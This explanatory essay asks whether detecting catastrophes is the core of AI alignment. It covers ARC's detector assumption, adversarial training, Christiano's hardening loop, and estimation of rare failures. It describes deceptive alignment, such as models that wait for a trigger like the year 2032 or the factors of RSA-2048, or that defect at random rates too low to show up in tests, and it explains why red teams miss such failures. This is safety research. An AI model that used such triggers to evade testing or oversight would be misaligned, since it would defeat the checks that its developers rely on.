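# Is detecting catastrophes the hard core of AI alignment or a separable subproblem?

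## What a catastrophe detector is and what is disputed

AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems that try to do what the people responsible for them intend. Part of this research aims more narrowly to ensure that a capable system never takes an action with disastrous, irreversible results, whatever else it gets wrong. Some of this narrower work relies on a catastrophe detector, a procedure that classifies an AI system's actions as catastrophic or not. Nobody yet knows how to build one that would work on a system more capable than its overseers. Researchers assume that such a detector exists and study how to produce a system that never triggers it.

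Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem that assumption leaves out. Critics think that recognising disastrous actions by a system smarter than its judges is the central difficulty of alignment, so assuming a detector only postpones it. Defenders think that a hard problem remains even with a perfect detector, and that people can work on the two problems separately.

### The engineering assistant

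The clearest example comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on the theory of alignment. ARC imagines a powerful AI engineering assistant, M, which reads a project description x and proposes an action M(x). Most bad proposals would only waste time or money, but M must never propose an action that would create a doomsday device. The detector C takes M(x) and returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. C can also take x when the action makes no sense without the request. A catastrophic input is any x that would lead M to behave catastrophically.

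ARC uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must not happen in the real world even once, such as destroying all life on Earth. It classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable rather than catastrophic. The threshold has risen since 2016, when Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, used a speeding car that hits a pedestrian as his example of a catastrophe in *Learning with catastrophes*. The higher threshold probably leaves fewer borderline cases for C to classify, but it also leaves fewer real examples from which to build C.

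ARC assumes that the detector C has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe M might produce, and that developers can find a useful M that never triggers C. Requiring a useful M rules out a detector that flags everything, because every M would trigger it. Requiring only a "reasonable chance" of detection allows C to err often, but there must be no catastrophic action that C has no chance of flagging.

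Developers could run such a C on everything M proposes and block whatever it flags. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes that this would take too much compute, but that developers can still use C in training. The assumption is plausible if C resembles the one in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), in which several GPT-5 models investigate at length whether M is doing anything suspicious. Blocking can also be dangerous. It requires a safe fallback, an action such as refusing that does no harm when a proposal is blocked. In an emergency there may be none, because an autopilot that declines to act, for example, still affects what happens to the aeroplane.

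So M has to be safe without C checking its outputs. ARC wants to know, and then reduce, the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from some distribution of inputs D.

### Adversarial training and deceptive alignment

Adversarial training is the usual way to reduce that probability. A red team searches for inputs on which M behaves catastrophically, as determined by C, and the developers train M until it no longer does so on those inputs. In the Alignment Research Center's 2025 version, the red team adjusts the distribution D to make catastrophes as likely as possible, without having to find individual inputs, while training adjusts M to make them as unlikely as possible on the same D.

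A model can come through all this and still fail. Ordinary users may make requests that the red team never considered. Hostile users may search harder than the red team did, and people often jailbreak AI systems shortly after release. ARC's remaining worry is that a model may avoid catastrophic behaviour because it suspects it is in training. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, where a model with harmful aims behaves well while it thinks it is being trained or tested.

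Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that infers the current year each time it receives an input, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until the year is 2032, when it does something completely different. A red team could change the dates on the articles, but an intelligent model would probably detect that the rest of the news did not fit and infer that it was being tested.

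A deceptive model could even misbehave at random, without a signal, at a rate too low to show up in training. ARC expects a model to spend far more time in use than in training, so these rare failures could still occur in use. As an illustration, if a model failed on one input in a million, developers would have about a one per cent chance of seeing any failures in ten thousand training inputs, but should expect about a hundred in a hundred million inputs in use.

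Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, writes that current AI systems are fully aware when they are under evaluation. This awareness does not make a model deceptive, but it removes one practical obstacle to deception.

### Two halves of alignment

The catastrophe detector is part of Christiano's 2021 proposal to split alignment into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes. In a low-stakes setting, any small number of decisions matters little, so developers can collect the system's mistakes and retrain it while the damage is still small. They mainly need a good objective, meaning a way of scoring decisions that rewards the right ones. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do irreversible harm before developers can retrain the system.

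AI systems can still be dangerous when stakes are low. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, AI systems could cause ruin if people did not understand the steps. Christiano started with the low-stakes half of the problem partly because he could define it precisely and did not yet know how to formulate the half about catastrophes.

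In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability* (2022) on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Ziegler, who led the adversarial training team at the safety research group Redwood Research, described the same division in terms of why each half is hard. One half is oversight, which is hard because people want powerful AI to do things they cannot do themselves, and often they cannot judge the results either. Filan gives the example of a robot that Amazon hires as chief executive. Amazon wants to reward it for decisions that raise long-run profit but cannot reliably tell which decisions those are.

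The other half of the problem is that rare failures are hard to remove. Suppose oversight is solved, so every action in training gets the right score. Producing that score might take many runs of an AI system or a panel of human experts, which is impractical for every action once the system is in use. The system therefore has to act correctly every time, or almost every time, without the score to correct it.

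When Filan asked where deceptive alignment fits, Ziegler placed it mainly with high-stakes failures, since a model can perform perfectly under a perfect training signal and then turn on its developers. He added that it is a mix, because poor oversight can also produce a model that fools the existing checks while pursuing some other goal.

Researchers assume a catastrophe detector, C, in order to study rare failures, but C is itself a tool for oversight. It has to judge the actions of a system that may be more capable than the people who built C. Assuming C therefore means assuming that oversight works for one narrow question, whether an action is disastrous. A good deal of the disagreement is about whether that question is much easier than oversight in general.

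### The two positions

*Learning with catastrophes* itself says that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. If so, critics can argue, a catastrophe detector would have to recognise actions that nobody knows how to recognise. Christiano's recent writing supports the premise that humans may miss such actions, although he runs ARC, which defends assuming a detector. In *Returning to ARC*, he reports that even people optimistic about monitoring and control typically expect the methods to break down eventually, when humans with untrusted advice cannot recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. David Matolcsi (2025) used to work at ARC, and by his account most of its theoretical work in his time assumed catastrophe detectors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he grants a slow, reliable detector for the sake of argument but doubts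 that it helps much, because he thinks researchers would still have to solve the general problem of spotting abnormal behaviour from a set of examples. In a companion post, *Low Probability Estimation*, he argues that extracting a scheming model's own estimate of when it will strike is more or less the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe.

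Defenders make a claim about what remains to be done once somebody has a detector, not a claim to have one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) identifies two separate problems with training a model M against a detector C. If M is smarter than C, it can find ways to fool C. Even if C were perfect, developers would have no efficient way to compute how often M triggers it, because random sampling is too slow when catastrophes are rare. Hilton, who works at ARC, calls this second problem a "challenging core" and stresses that it is the purely formal task of calculating the probability of a well-defined event. He treats defining the event as a separate problem that would remain even if the formal one were solved. In 2024 ARC thought it was more likely to fail at estimating the probability of catastrophe than at finding a specification of catastrophe whose probability was worth estimating, so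 it gave little priority to research on detectors.

That bet is a judgement unsupported by experiment, and later reports from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) do not strengthen it. The 2024 plan for a sturdier detector relied on mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where an output looks good for a different internal reason than usual. Two years on, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's own view, describes the idea as mostly on hold. He writes that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. He also thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is what to align a model to, a question that is broader than detecting catastrophes but includes the same need for a trustworthy standard. Some neglect is to be expected from an organisation that chose to work on estimation first, but it leaves the more optimistic half of the bet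 untested.

### What "separable" can mean

A problem can be the hardest part of alignment and still be separable from the rest. If ARC is right that estimation is more likely to fail, that helps locate the difficulty but is only weak evidence about whether the parts are separable. "Separable" can refer to any of three claims, and people often treat an argument for one as an argument for another.

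One claim is that researchers can state the subproblem on its own. This fits estimation better than detection. Given D, M and C, estimation means finding the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, which is well defined even if C is a poor detector. Detection is harder to state precisely because nobody has a formal definition of "large-scale harm".

Another claim is that researchers can solve the subproblem alone, or at least make checkable progress on it without solving the other problem. They already do this with harmless stand-ins for catastrophes. Hilton and his colleagues used small language models and defined a "catastrophe" as the model's top-ranked output being one randomly chosen word, such as "tree". Ziegler's team used a program that continues fan fiction, and counted a new sentence as a catastrophe if it introduced an injury that was not already in the story. Matolcsi's doubt applies here,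 because a method that works on a stand-in may still depend on solving the general problem when the model is a schemer and the catastrophe is real.

The most demanding claim is that the solutions combine into a safe system. Suppose one team delivers a flawless estimator and another delivers a good detector, C, with a single blind spot. The probability of catastrophe is the probability of a catastrophe that C flags plus the probability of one that C misses. The estimator measures how often C fires, so it counts flagged catastrophes and false alarms but omits missed catastrophes. Developers can therefore train M until the estimate is close to zero without reducing the probability of a missed catastrophe. That probability could even rise if training pushes M towards actions that C never flags. The finished system is then unsafe, even though the estimation problem could easily be stated separately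 and the estimator works as specified.

Filan asked Ziegler whether solving both parts of the larger division, oversight and rare failures, would make everything fine by construction. Ziegler answered, "I think that's the hope, yeah," at least for alignment problems.

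## Training a model when catastrophes can be recognised perfectly

Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector C that is never wrong. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano worked out what they would still have to do.

### The 2016 model

A model M interacts with an environment over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything M observed and did. Developers want M to learn quickly how to earn a high reward.

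Developers can also consult C, which Christiano calls an oracle. His example is a quality-assurance analyst who reads a transcript and says whether it looks catastrophic. For powerful systems, he wants C to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than M, which is a large requirement in itself. C can judge any sequence of observations and actions, including invented ones, so developers can start training M against catastrophes before it has done anything in the real world. Once M is acting in the real world, it can no longer consult C, because there is no time to wait for the analyst.

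Christiano measures the probability of a catastrophic failure separately from the total reward M earns if no such failure happens, so a high reward cannot make up for a catastrophe. M should do as well as the best policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that never makes a catastrophic decision. In a second version of the setup, M first trains on a large batch of episodes in which catastrophes do no harm, and only its later performance counts.

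Machine learning cannot normally guarantee anything like this. Training makes a model do well on average in situations like those it was trained on, so a guarantee about rare events needs strong statistical assumptions about what the model will encounter next. Christiano instead assumes that at least one policy never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does.

### Judging decisions or outcomes

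The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on *Learning with catastrophes* that this assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose C evaluates only outcomes, and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate. For any observation that C would classify as catastrophic, such as a news report that a city lies in ruins, some possible environment produces that observation no matter what M does. No policy is then free of catastrophes, so the task is impossible. To make it possible, developers must either limit what the environment can do or have C evaluate M's actions as well as the results.

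Christiano leans towards judging actions. In his post, he proposes that C should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if M made a catastrophically bad decision and M's observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect M to handle them. These conditions clear M if the city falls for reasons unrelated to M, or if M fails in a situation too strange to count. When another commenter, rmoehn, quoted the conditions, Shah replied that the post never states that C must be able to tell what M is accountable for. He thought the post should at least mention this as a necessary property, and rmoehn agreed.

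Shah also thought that judging actions changes the goal. If C checks whether M's actions would knowably cause something bad, then training removes only the catastrophes that M could have foreseen. He described this as training for "robust corrigibility" rather than for never letting a catastrophe happen. Roughly, a corrigible AI system helps people oversee and correct it and does not work against them, but it could still cause a disaster by mistake.

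The weaker goal may be more sensible. As rmoehn observed, a system that had to prevent every catastrophe would have a reason to put a lot of effort into foreseeing and preventing them, leaving less for its actual task. Evan Hubinger uses a similarly forgiving standard in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research he did at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. He wants the model's behaviour always to be "acceptable", which includes making honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting at all.

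But the weaker goal makes C harder to specify. Anyone can check afterwards whether the city survived, but judging whether M could have known that its action would destroy the city requires knowing what M knew, and a model more capable than its judges may know things they don't. A perfect C of this kind would need some access to M's knowledge, which is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids this in its engineering example by having C check only for large-scale harm and assuming that a useful M never needs to trigger C. That assumption is more plausible for an assistant that can turn down any project than for a system whose every option carries some risk.

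Shah at first wondered whether developers need to train systems specifically to avoid catastrophes, since even a fairly weak corrigible system would know enough to avoid them in practice. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that developers might need this training to get a corrigible system in the first place. Without it, a system could look corrigible in training and then use its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal once deployed. Shah accepted this argument.

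Later work on corrigibility has not removed the need to deal with rare failures. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces a system's single reward with five, which in order of priority cover deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. They are weighted so that gains on a lower one cannot outweigh losses on a higher one. Nayebi proves that such a system is exactly corrigible in a one-round game about whether a human can switch it off, and he extends the guarantee to many rounds and to systems that have learned the five rewards only approximately. But he measures that approximation by its average error, which can be small even when the error on a rare input is large. There is also little practical evidence. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal, said in an interview with Wilbin that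 essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

### The hardening loop

If C cost nothing to run, developers could make any competent learner safe with a simple procedure. Christiano calls it "hardening" the learner. Before each real episode, developers do the following:

1. They run M in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
2. If C marks a transcript as catastrophic, they add it to M's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
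3. If C marks none of them, they let M begin the real episode.

This process must end. Ordinary rewards never fall below 0, so a reward of −1 makes a catastrophe worse for M than any other outcome. By assumption, some policy avoids catastrophes, so M always has a better policy to learn. A competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it finds such a policy, and each pass through step 2 is one of those mistakes. Christiano puts the maximum number of passes at the time M needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

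When the loop ends, M behaves safely in every possible environment, including the real one. Christiano doesn't need the usual statistical assumptions because nobody has to know which environments are likely. Developers repeat the loop before every episode because M keeps learning, which may change how it behaves in other environments.

Step 1 is the problem, because the number of environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If M receives one of two possible observations at each of 100 time steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. A real system receives documents or camera images, which can vary in far more than two ways.

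A perfect C can correctly classify any transcript that developers give it, but it doesn't help them search for the transcripts worth checking. The loop is therefore good evidence for the defenders' claim that solving detection leaves a hard problem unsolved, at least when M must act without C.

### Replacing the search with a game

Christiano replaces the search with a game between M and an adversary, B, a second AI system that acts as the environment. B supplies the observations, M chooses the actions, and they alternate until they have produced a full transcript for C to judge. If the transcript is catastrophic, developers add it to M's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1. If it is harmless, B receives −1. M goes on to a real episode only after N harmless games in a row, where N is a number that developers choose.

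This is a form of adversarial training. It takes far less computation than searching every environment, but it shows only that B did not find an environment that leads M into a catastrophe, whereas the full search shows that none exists. If B has a probability p of winning any single game, M survives N games in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in a thousand and N at a thousand, M would still pass about 37 per cent of the time. Playing more games helps catch failures that B finds occasionally, but not failures in environments that B would never try. Christiano hoped that B could become good enough that, if it failed to cause a catastrophe, the real environment would fail to cause one too. Even so, he wrote that the approach had serious problems and that he did not think it could work on its own.

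The game also has the same three gaps as any red team. Ordinary users expose one and hostile users expose another, and developers can narrow both by making B stronger and running it for longer. The third gap is a model that behaves well because it suspects it is in training. Strengthening B does not work here, because the model can wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that B cannot produce.

Hubinger describes such a signal, which he credits to Christiano. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two primes. When Hubinger wrote, nobody had published those primes, though somebody probably would one day. A deceptive M could check every input for them and misbehave only when they appeared. Checking takes a single multiplication, but B would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehaviour, so B would lose every game. In Hilton's example, a model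 waits for the year 2032, and the red team can at least try to fake that signal, but nobody can fake the factors of a number. C would flag the misbehaviour at once if anybody could trigger it in training.

For a deceptive M that misbehaves at random instead, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calculates how much a clean training record should reassure developers. Suppose M has behaved acceptably on m training steps and will face n more steps in use, with inputs drawn from the same distribution. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in use is n/(m + n + 1). This is about one half when training and use are equally long. It is small only when training is much longer than use, and ARC expects the opposite.

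Because B cannot produce some signals, Christiano proposed letting it describe an input instead of constructing one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. The rules for these descriptions have to exclude ones such as "inputs that would make M want to kill everyone", because M could not be expected to behave well on those inputs. They also have to leave B enough freedom to describe any real failure without much difficulty.

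However, developers cannot run M on a description of an input, so even a perfect C has no action to judge. They have to work out from M's internals how it would behave if the described input arrived. To address this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now says it plans to estimate the rate of catastrophe and train M until the estimate is acceptably small.

### Why developers cannot simply filter every action

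If C is perfect, training seems unnecessary, because developers could block whatever C flags. Ziegler told Filan that his team worked with a filter of this kind for its story-writing program, in which the system keeps drawing continuations until a classifier accepts one. Redrawing takes little extra computation when failures are rare. If C rejects one proposal in a million, the system averages barely more than one draw per answer.

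Running C is the expensive part. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. If C is a group of AI systems that investigates each proposal at length, and each investigation costs a thousand times as much as the proposal, then filtering raises the total cost about a thousandfold. Developers could save money by checking a random one per cent of proposals, but they would then miss 99 per cent of the catastrophes. Still, the obstacle is financial, and a developer might well pay to filter proposals from the few systems that could do irreversible harm.

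Money does not help when M must act before C can respond. A commenter on *Learning with catastrophes*, avturchin, suggested training a fast imitation of C that M could consult when there was no time to consult C. M would also prefer plans that still pass after small changes, so a self-driving car would not try to drift between two pedestrians. This might well reduce the risk, especially if M and the imitation fail on different inputs. But the imitation is also a trained model that has to be right in rare cases, so developers would face the same problem training it as they did training M.

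Spending money doesn't help either when M has no safe fallback, as with the autopilot. Sampling another proposal from M may not help, because if M is deceptive and has received the signal that triggers its bad behaviour, every new proposal may be as bad as the last.

In many settings, none of these obstacles is serious. The engineering assistant is probably one example, since a project can usually wait a day for C's verdict and nobody dies if the assistant turns it down. In such settings, a perfect C removes almost all of the problem of rare failures. C would stop every catastrophic proposal even if M were deceptive or responded to signals that no red team could reproduce. Developers would not need to find the failures in advance or estimate how often they occur. They could also retrain M on each blocked proposal, which turns a high-stakes setting into something close to a low-stakes one.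 They would still have to make M useful enough that C does not keep blocking it, and watch for harm that builds up through many small steps.

The critics therefore have a good case that detection was most of the difficulty for decisions of this kind. The defenders' problem is hard because C is too slow or expensive to use when it matters, or because blocking is unsafe.

The comparison changes again when C is imperfect. ARC discusses a detector so weak that it might catch a skilled robber only once in a trillion attempts. Such a detector would be worthless as a filter, but it might still be useful in training if developers could measure and reduce a probability that small. Filtering needs a far more reliable C, although training then has much less to achieve.

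### Learning from a limited number of trials

Developers also need to know how many trials to run before they can trust M, which neither the full search nor the game specifies. *Online Learning 2*, a post that credits its idea to Jessica Taylor, answers this for a simplified case called a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. Here each arm represents a whole way of behaving. The learner first explores in a phase where catastrophes do no harm, because they happen in simulation or because human overseers only evaluate them. It then commits to one arm for use in the real world.

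The payoff of an arm is its reward minus a penalty, which is its risk of catastrophe divided by τ, a very small number that expresses how much risk is tolerable. If τ is one in a million and the largest possible reward, b, is 1, then the penalty for an arm that is certain to cause a catastrophe is a million times the largest reward. Such large, rare penalties make learning slow. With a standard method that samples ordinary inputs, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to (b + 1/τ)².

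Taylor proposes giving the learner a rough guess about which inputs are dangerous. Each arm has a true "risk distribution", which is the probability that each input is the one involved, given that the arm causes a catastrophe. The learner does not know this distribution, but its guess has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every input at least 1/a of its true weight, for some known number a. The learner samples inputs from the guess, corrects for having sampled dangerous inputs too often, and caps the penalty at a(b + ε), where ε is the shortfall in payoff that developers will accept. *Online Learning 2* shows that the number of trials then grows in proportion to (b + a(b + ε))², which no longer depends on τ. With the values above, a at 100 and ε at 0.1, the learner needs about 80 million times fewer trials.

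Capping penalties does not hide the worst arms. The post assumes that some arm carries no risk, so the best payoff is at least zero, and any arm within ε of the best must have a payoff above −ε. Since its reward is at most *b*, its average penalty must be below *b* + ε. The grain of truth ensures that no single corrected penalty for such an arm is more than *a* times its average, so the cap never affects it. A more dangerous arm may hit the cap, but its remaining penalty is still large enough to rule it out.

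This guarantee is weaker than the one from the hardening loop, which was for safety in every environment. Here, with high probability, the learner ends up with an arm whose average risk per decision is below τ(b + ε) on the inputs it will meet in use. The number of trials also grows in proportion to the number of arms, which is manageable for a dozen candidate policies but infeasible for all the policies a neural network could learn.

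A commenter noted that the method resembles repeatedly testing an arm on inputs that look dangerous. The reply agreed with much of this, but said the main difference is that the method aims for a chosen trade-off between reward and risk instead of zero risk. Most of the saving therefore comes from the guess, and the post acknowledges that a good guess may be very hard to get, because it needs a grain of truth for every arm on every input. For example, suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The guess would have to give weight to inputs containing those factors, and the learner would then have to sample one, which nobody could do.

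The post lists other assumptions that may fail, including that developers know which inputs M will meet in use and that M cannot escape its simulation. If M can escape, catastrophes during exploration can cause real harm. Taylor's idea extends to a harder version of the problem, in which an adversary picks the inputs and the learner decides at each step whether to explore or to act. Over T steps, both the number of exploration steps and the lost payoff grow only as T^(5/6), so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the learner's time. But the learner still has to be able to explore without consequences, and it still needs an arm that is never catastrophic. Staying still may serve as that arm for some machines, but it may not for a car in moving traffic.

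More recent theory deals with learners whose mistakes have real consequences. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves that some goals are impossible when a single action can do irreparable harm, and gives a cautious algorithm whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero as long as the distribution of inputs stays fixed. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the learner has no oracle but can ask a mentor a limited number of questions while it acts.

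## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If developers cannot run the detector C on every action, and their red team has stopped finding failures, they still need to know how likely a catastrophe is. They want to estimate P(C(M(x)) = 1), the probability that C flags M's action on an input x drawn from a distribution D. Low probability estimation is the problem of doing this when the probability is too small to measure by testing.

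Developers test by drawing inputs from D, running M and C on them, and counting the catastrophes. A model that fails once in a million uses will probably pass ten thousand tests, as in the earlier example, and then cause about ten catastrophes in ten million uses. Developers would need three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one catastrophe, and about a hundred million to measure the rate to within 10 per cent or so. If 10,000 tests produce no catastrophes, developers can be fairly confident that the rate is below three in 10,000. But as Matolcsi points out, they cannot tell whether it is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Ten million uses would produce about a hundred catastrophes at the first rate and almost certainly none at the second.

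A rough estimate might be enough to tell a deceptive model from a benign one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident, whereas a deceptive model takes them deliberately when it thinks the moment is right. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests will probably mistake one for real use now and then. Its rate of catastrophe on test inputs would be far too low to observe but still well above a benign model's. Telling the models apart this way depends on C's false alarms being rarer than the deceptive model's mistakes.

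### Using structure in place of samples

*Competing with sampling* gives ARC's simplest illustration. Suppose researchers look inside C and find that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that these conditions are independent on D, so one holding doesn't change the probability of the others. If each holds one time in a million, all three hold together with probability (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see this once. Measuring each condition separately takes about a million runs, so the whole estimate takes about 3 million.

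That figure is for a rough estimate, since a million runs would show each condition only about once. A hundred times as many runs would bring the error below 20 per cent, and the total number of runs would still be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. The bigger risk is that the conditions are not independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

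The same mistake can happen with the parts of a network. ARC gives the example of a small logic circuit that computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). On random bits, each half is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both halves use x₂. ARC's approach is to presume independence and correct the estimate wherever an explanation of the network shows a connection like this one.

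ARC expects the explanation for a real network to be about as large as the network and possibly just as hard for people to understand. An algorithm would use it to produce the estimate, so nobody would have to understand it. Most other research on the insides of neural networks aims for explanations that a person can follow.

### Following activations through the layers

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, and computes a new list from them. If C is also a neural network, developers can attach it to the end of M and treat the two as one longer network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

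In 2024 ARC described a way to push a whole distribution through this network instead of one input at a time:

1. Describe the inputs by a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. It needs only a mean for each number and a covariance for each pair, which measures how far the two vary together.
2. Calculate the means and covariances of the activations after the next layer.
3. Treat those activations as Gaussian too, although they no longer quite are, and repeat until the last layer.
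4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

Developers could then train M without finding a catastrophic input. The red team would choose the means and covariances of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves.

Gaussians may miss whatever matters in rare cases, so ARC also considered describing activations as a sum of independent features that an algorithm learns. But the usual measure of fit rewards accuracy on typical inputs. A feature for "lethality" would help predict a catastrophe, but the algorithm could leave it out because it might be almost useless for describing typical inputs. ARC calls finding a better measure one of the major open questions for this approach.

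ARC also thinks the layer-by-layer framework is fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. The first is that it loses information about how earlier layers computed their outputs. Suppose a function h returns 1 on half of all inputs, in a pattern too complicated to summarise. The first layer computes h(x) and passes on both x and the result. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1. But the method doesn't keep the link between x and the first result, so it treats the two results as independent and estimates the probability of a 1 as one half. To avoid this error, researchers would have to model all the layers together and notice that two of them do the same computation.

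The other flaw concerns which combinations of activations the description should allow. If it allows combinations that no input could produce, the estimate can go wrong when M contains a step that checks whether its own activations are consistent. The check always passes, but the estimate would give it some chance of failing, and would then be wrong about everything that depends on the check. If the description allows only combinations that some input produces, the estimate can be above zero only if the description includes an actual catastrophic input, and finding one may be infeasible. ARC's example is a function that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one of its N inputs, where finding out which takes too much computation. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N), but this method would generally have to give 0. ARC tentatively proposes keeping track of summary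 figures, such as means and correlations, without requiring that any real distribution fit all of them.

### An experiment on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several estimation methods on cases where they could find the true probability. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. Wu and Hilton chose one particular token and treated its getting the highest score as a stand-in for a catastrophe. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation.

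To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these with only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost never see the target at all. (The "true" values at the bottom of the range are rough themselves, since they come from about four occurrences.)

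Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. An input that the new distribution makes a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The first method makes a token more likely at a given position if it tends to raise the target's score there. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs on which the target scores highly, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton adapted it from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

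Their main structural method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes the parts are also independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into as many as 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. As a simple baseline, Wu and Hilton also fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

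Both forms of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which in turn beat the bell curve. The bell curve barely beat giving every token the same best-fitting estimate, which is about the best ordinary sampling could do here. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because those models respond more to combinations of tokens.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason the structural method can go wrong. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. If the activations are not Gaussian, recombining the parts as if they were independent can bias the estimate.

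Matolcsi calls the experiment a negative result for the methods of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and he is right for this setting. But the setting suits importance sampling, because inputs that produce a given token are rare but not especially hard to find. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* contrasts this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives the sensible answer, 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model that hides its behaviour from tests might be more like the hash model than like the small transformers in the experiment, and Wu and Hilton did not test such a model.

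Importance sampling also adds little as a way to make models safer, because it works by finding inputs that cause the failure, and training on those inputs is ordinary adversarial training. Quadratic Logit Decomposition could in principle reduce failures that nobody can find, but so far it has been the less accurate method. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that single-token outputs are unrealistic, since developers could easily filter them. The behaviour people worry about involves long stretches of text or a series of actions.

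Another approach extrapolates from test results without looking inside the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method suits failures that become gradually more likely as queries get more unusual. It would not help with a model that changes its behaviour on a signal missing from the tests, because the tests would show no trend to extrapolate.

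### How accurate an estimate can be

ARC accepts that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, even if the program runs quickly. A fast method for doing this would therefore give a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

ARC uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, to explain what is still possible. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables to hold. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause. One of ARC's examples has three clauses and five variables, and 20 of the 32 possible settings satisfy it, or 62.5 per cent. Each clause alone holds in seven settings out of eight, so presuming independence gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or about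 67 per cent. A closer look at the formula shows that every pair of clauses contains opposite conditions on some variable, so no two clauses can fail together. The three failure rates of 1/8 therefore add up to 3/8, which gives the exact answer of 5/8.

Large formulas have too much structure for anyone to find all of it this way, and even deciding whether the probability is zero is NP-hard. If M causes a catastrophe whenever its input satisfies some large formula F, no estimator could reliably determine whether such inputs exist. ARC replies that the estimator doesn't need to, as long as its estimate draws on as much information as was available in M or the process that trained M. If F is random, neither contains special information about its solutions, and the average over random formulas is a reasonable estimate. If training selected F because it has many solutions, that information was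 present during training, and a second process that tracked the training could have recorded it.

This weaker goal is sensible because the main fear is a model that causes a catastrophe on purpose. It leaves out accidents that nobody, including the model, could have foreseen. It also makes the whole plan depend on what it means for an estimate to be as well informed as a model.

### The matching sampling principle

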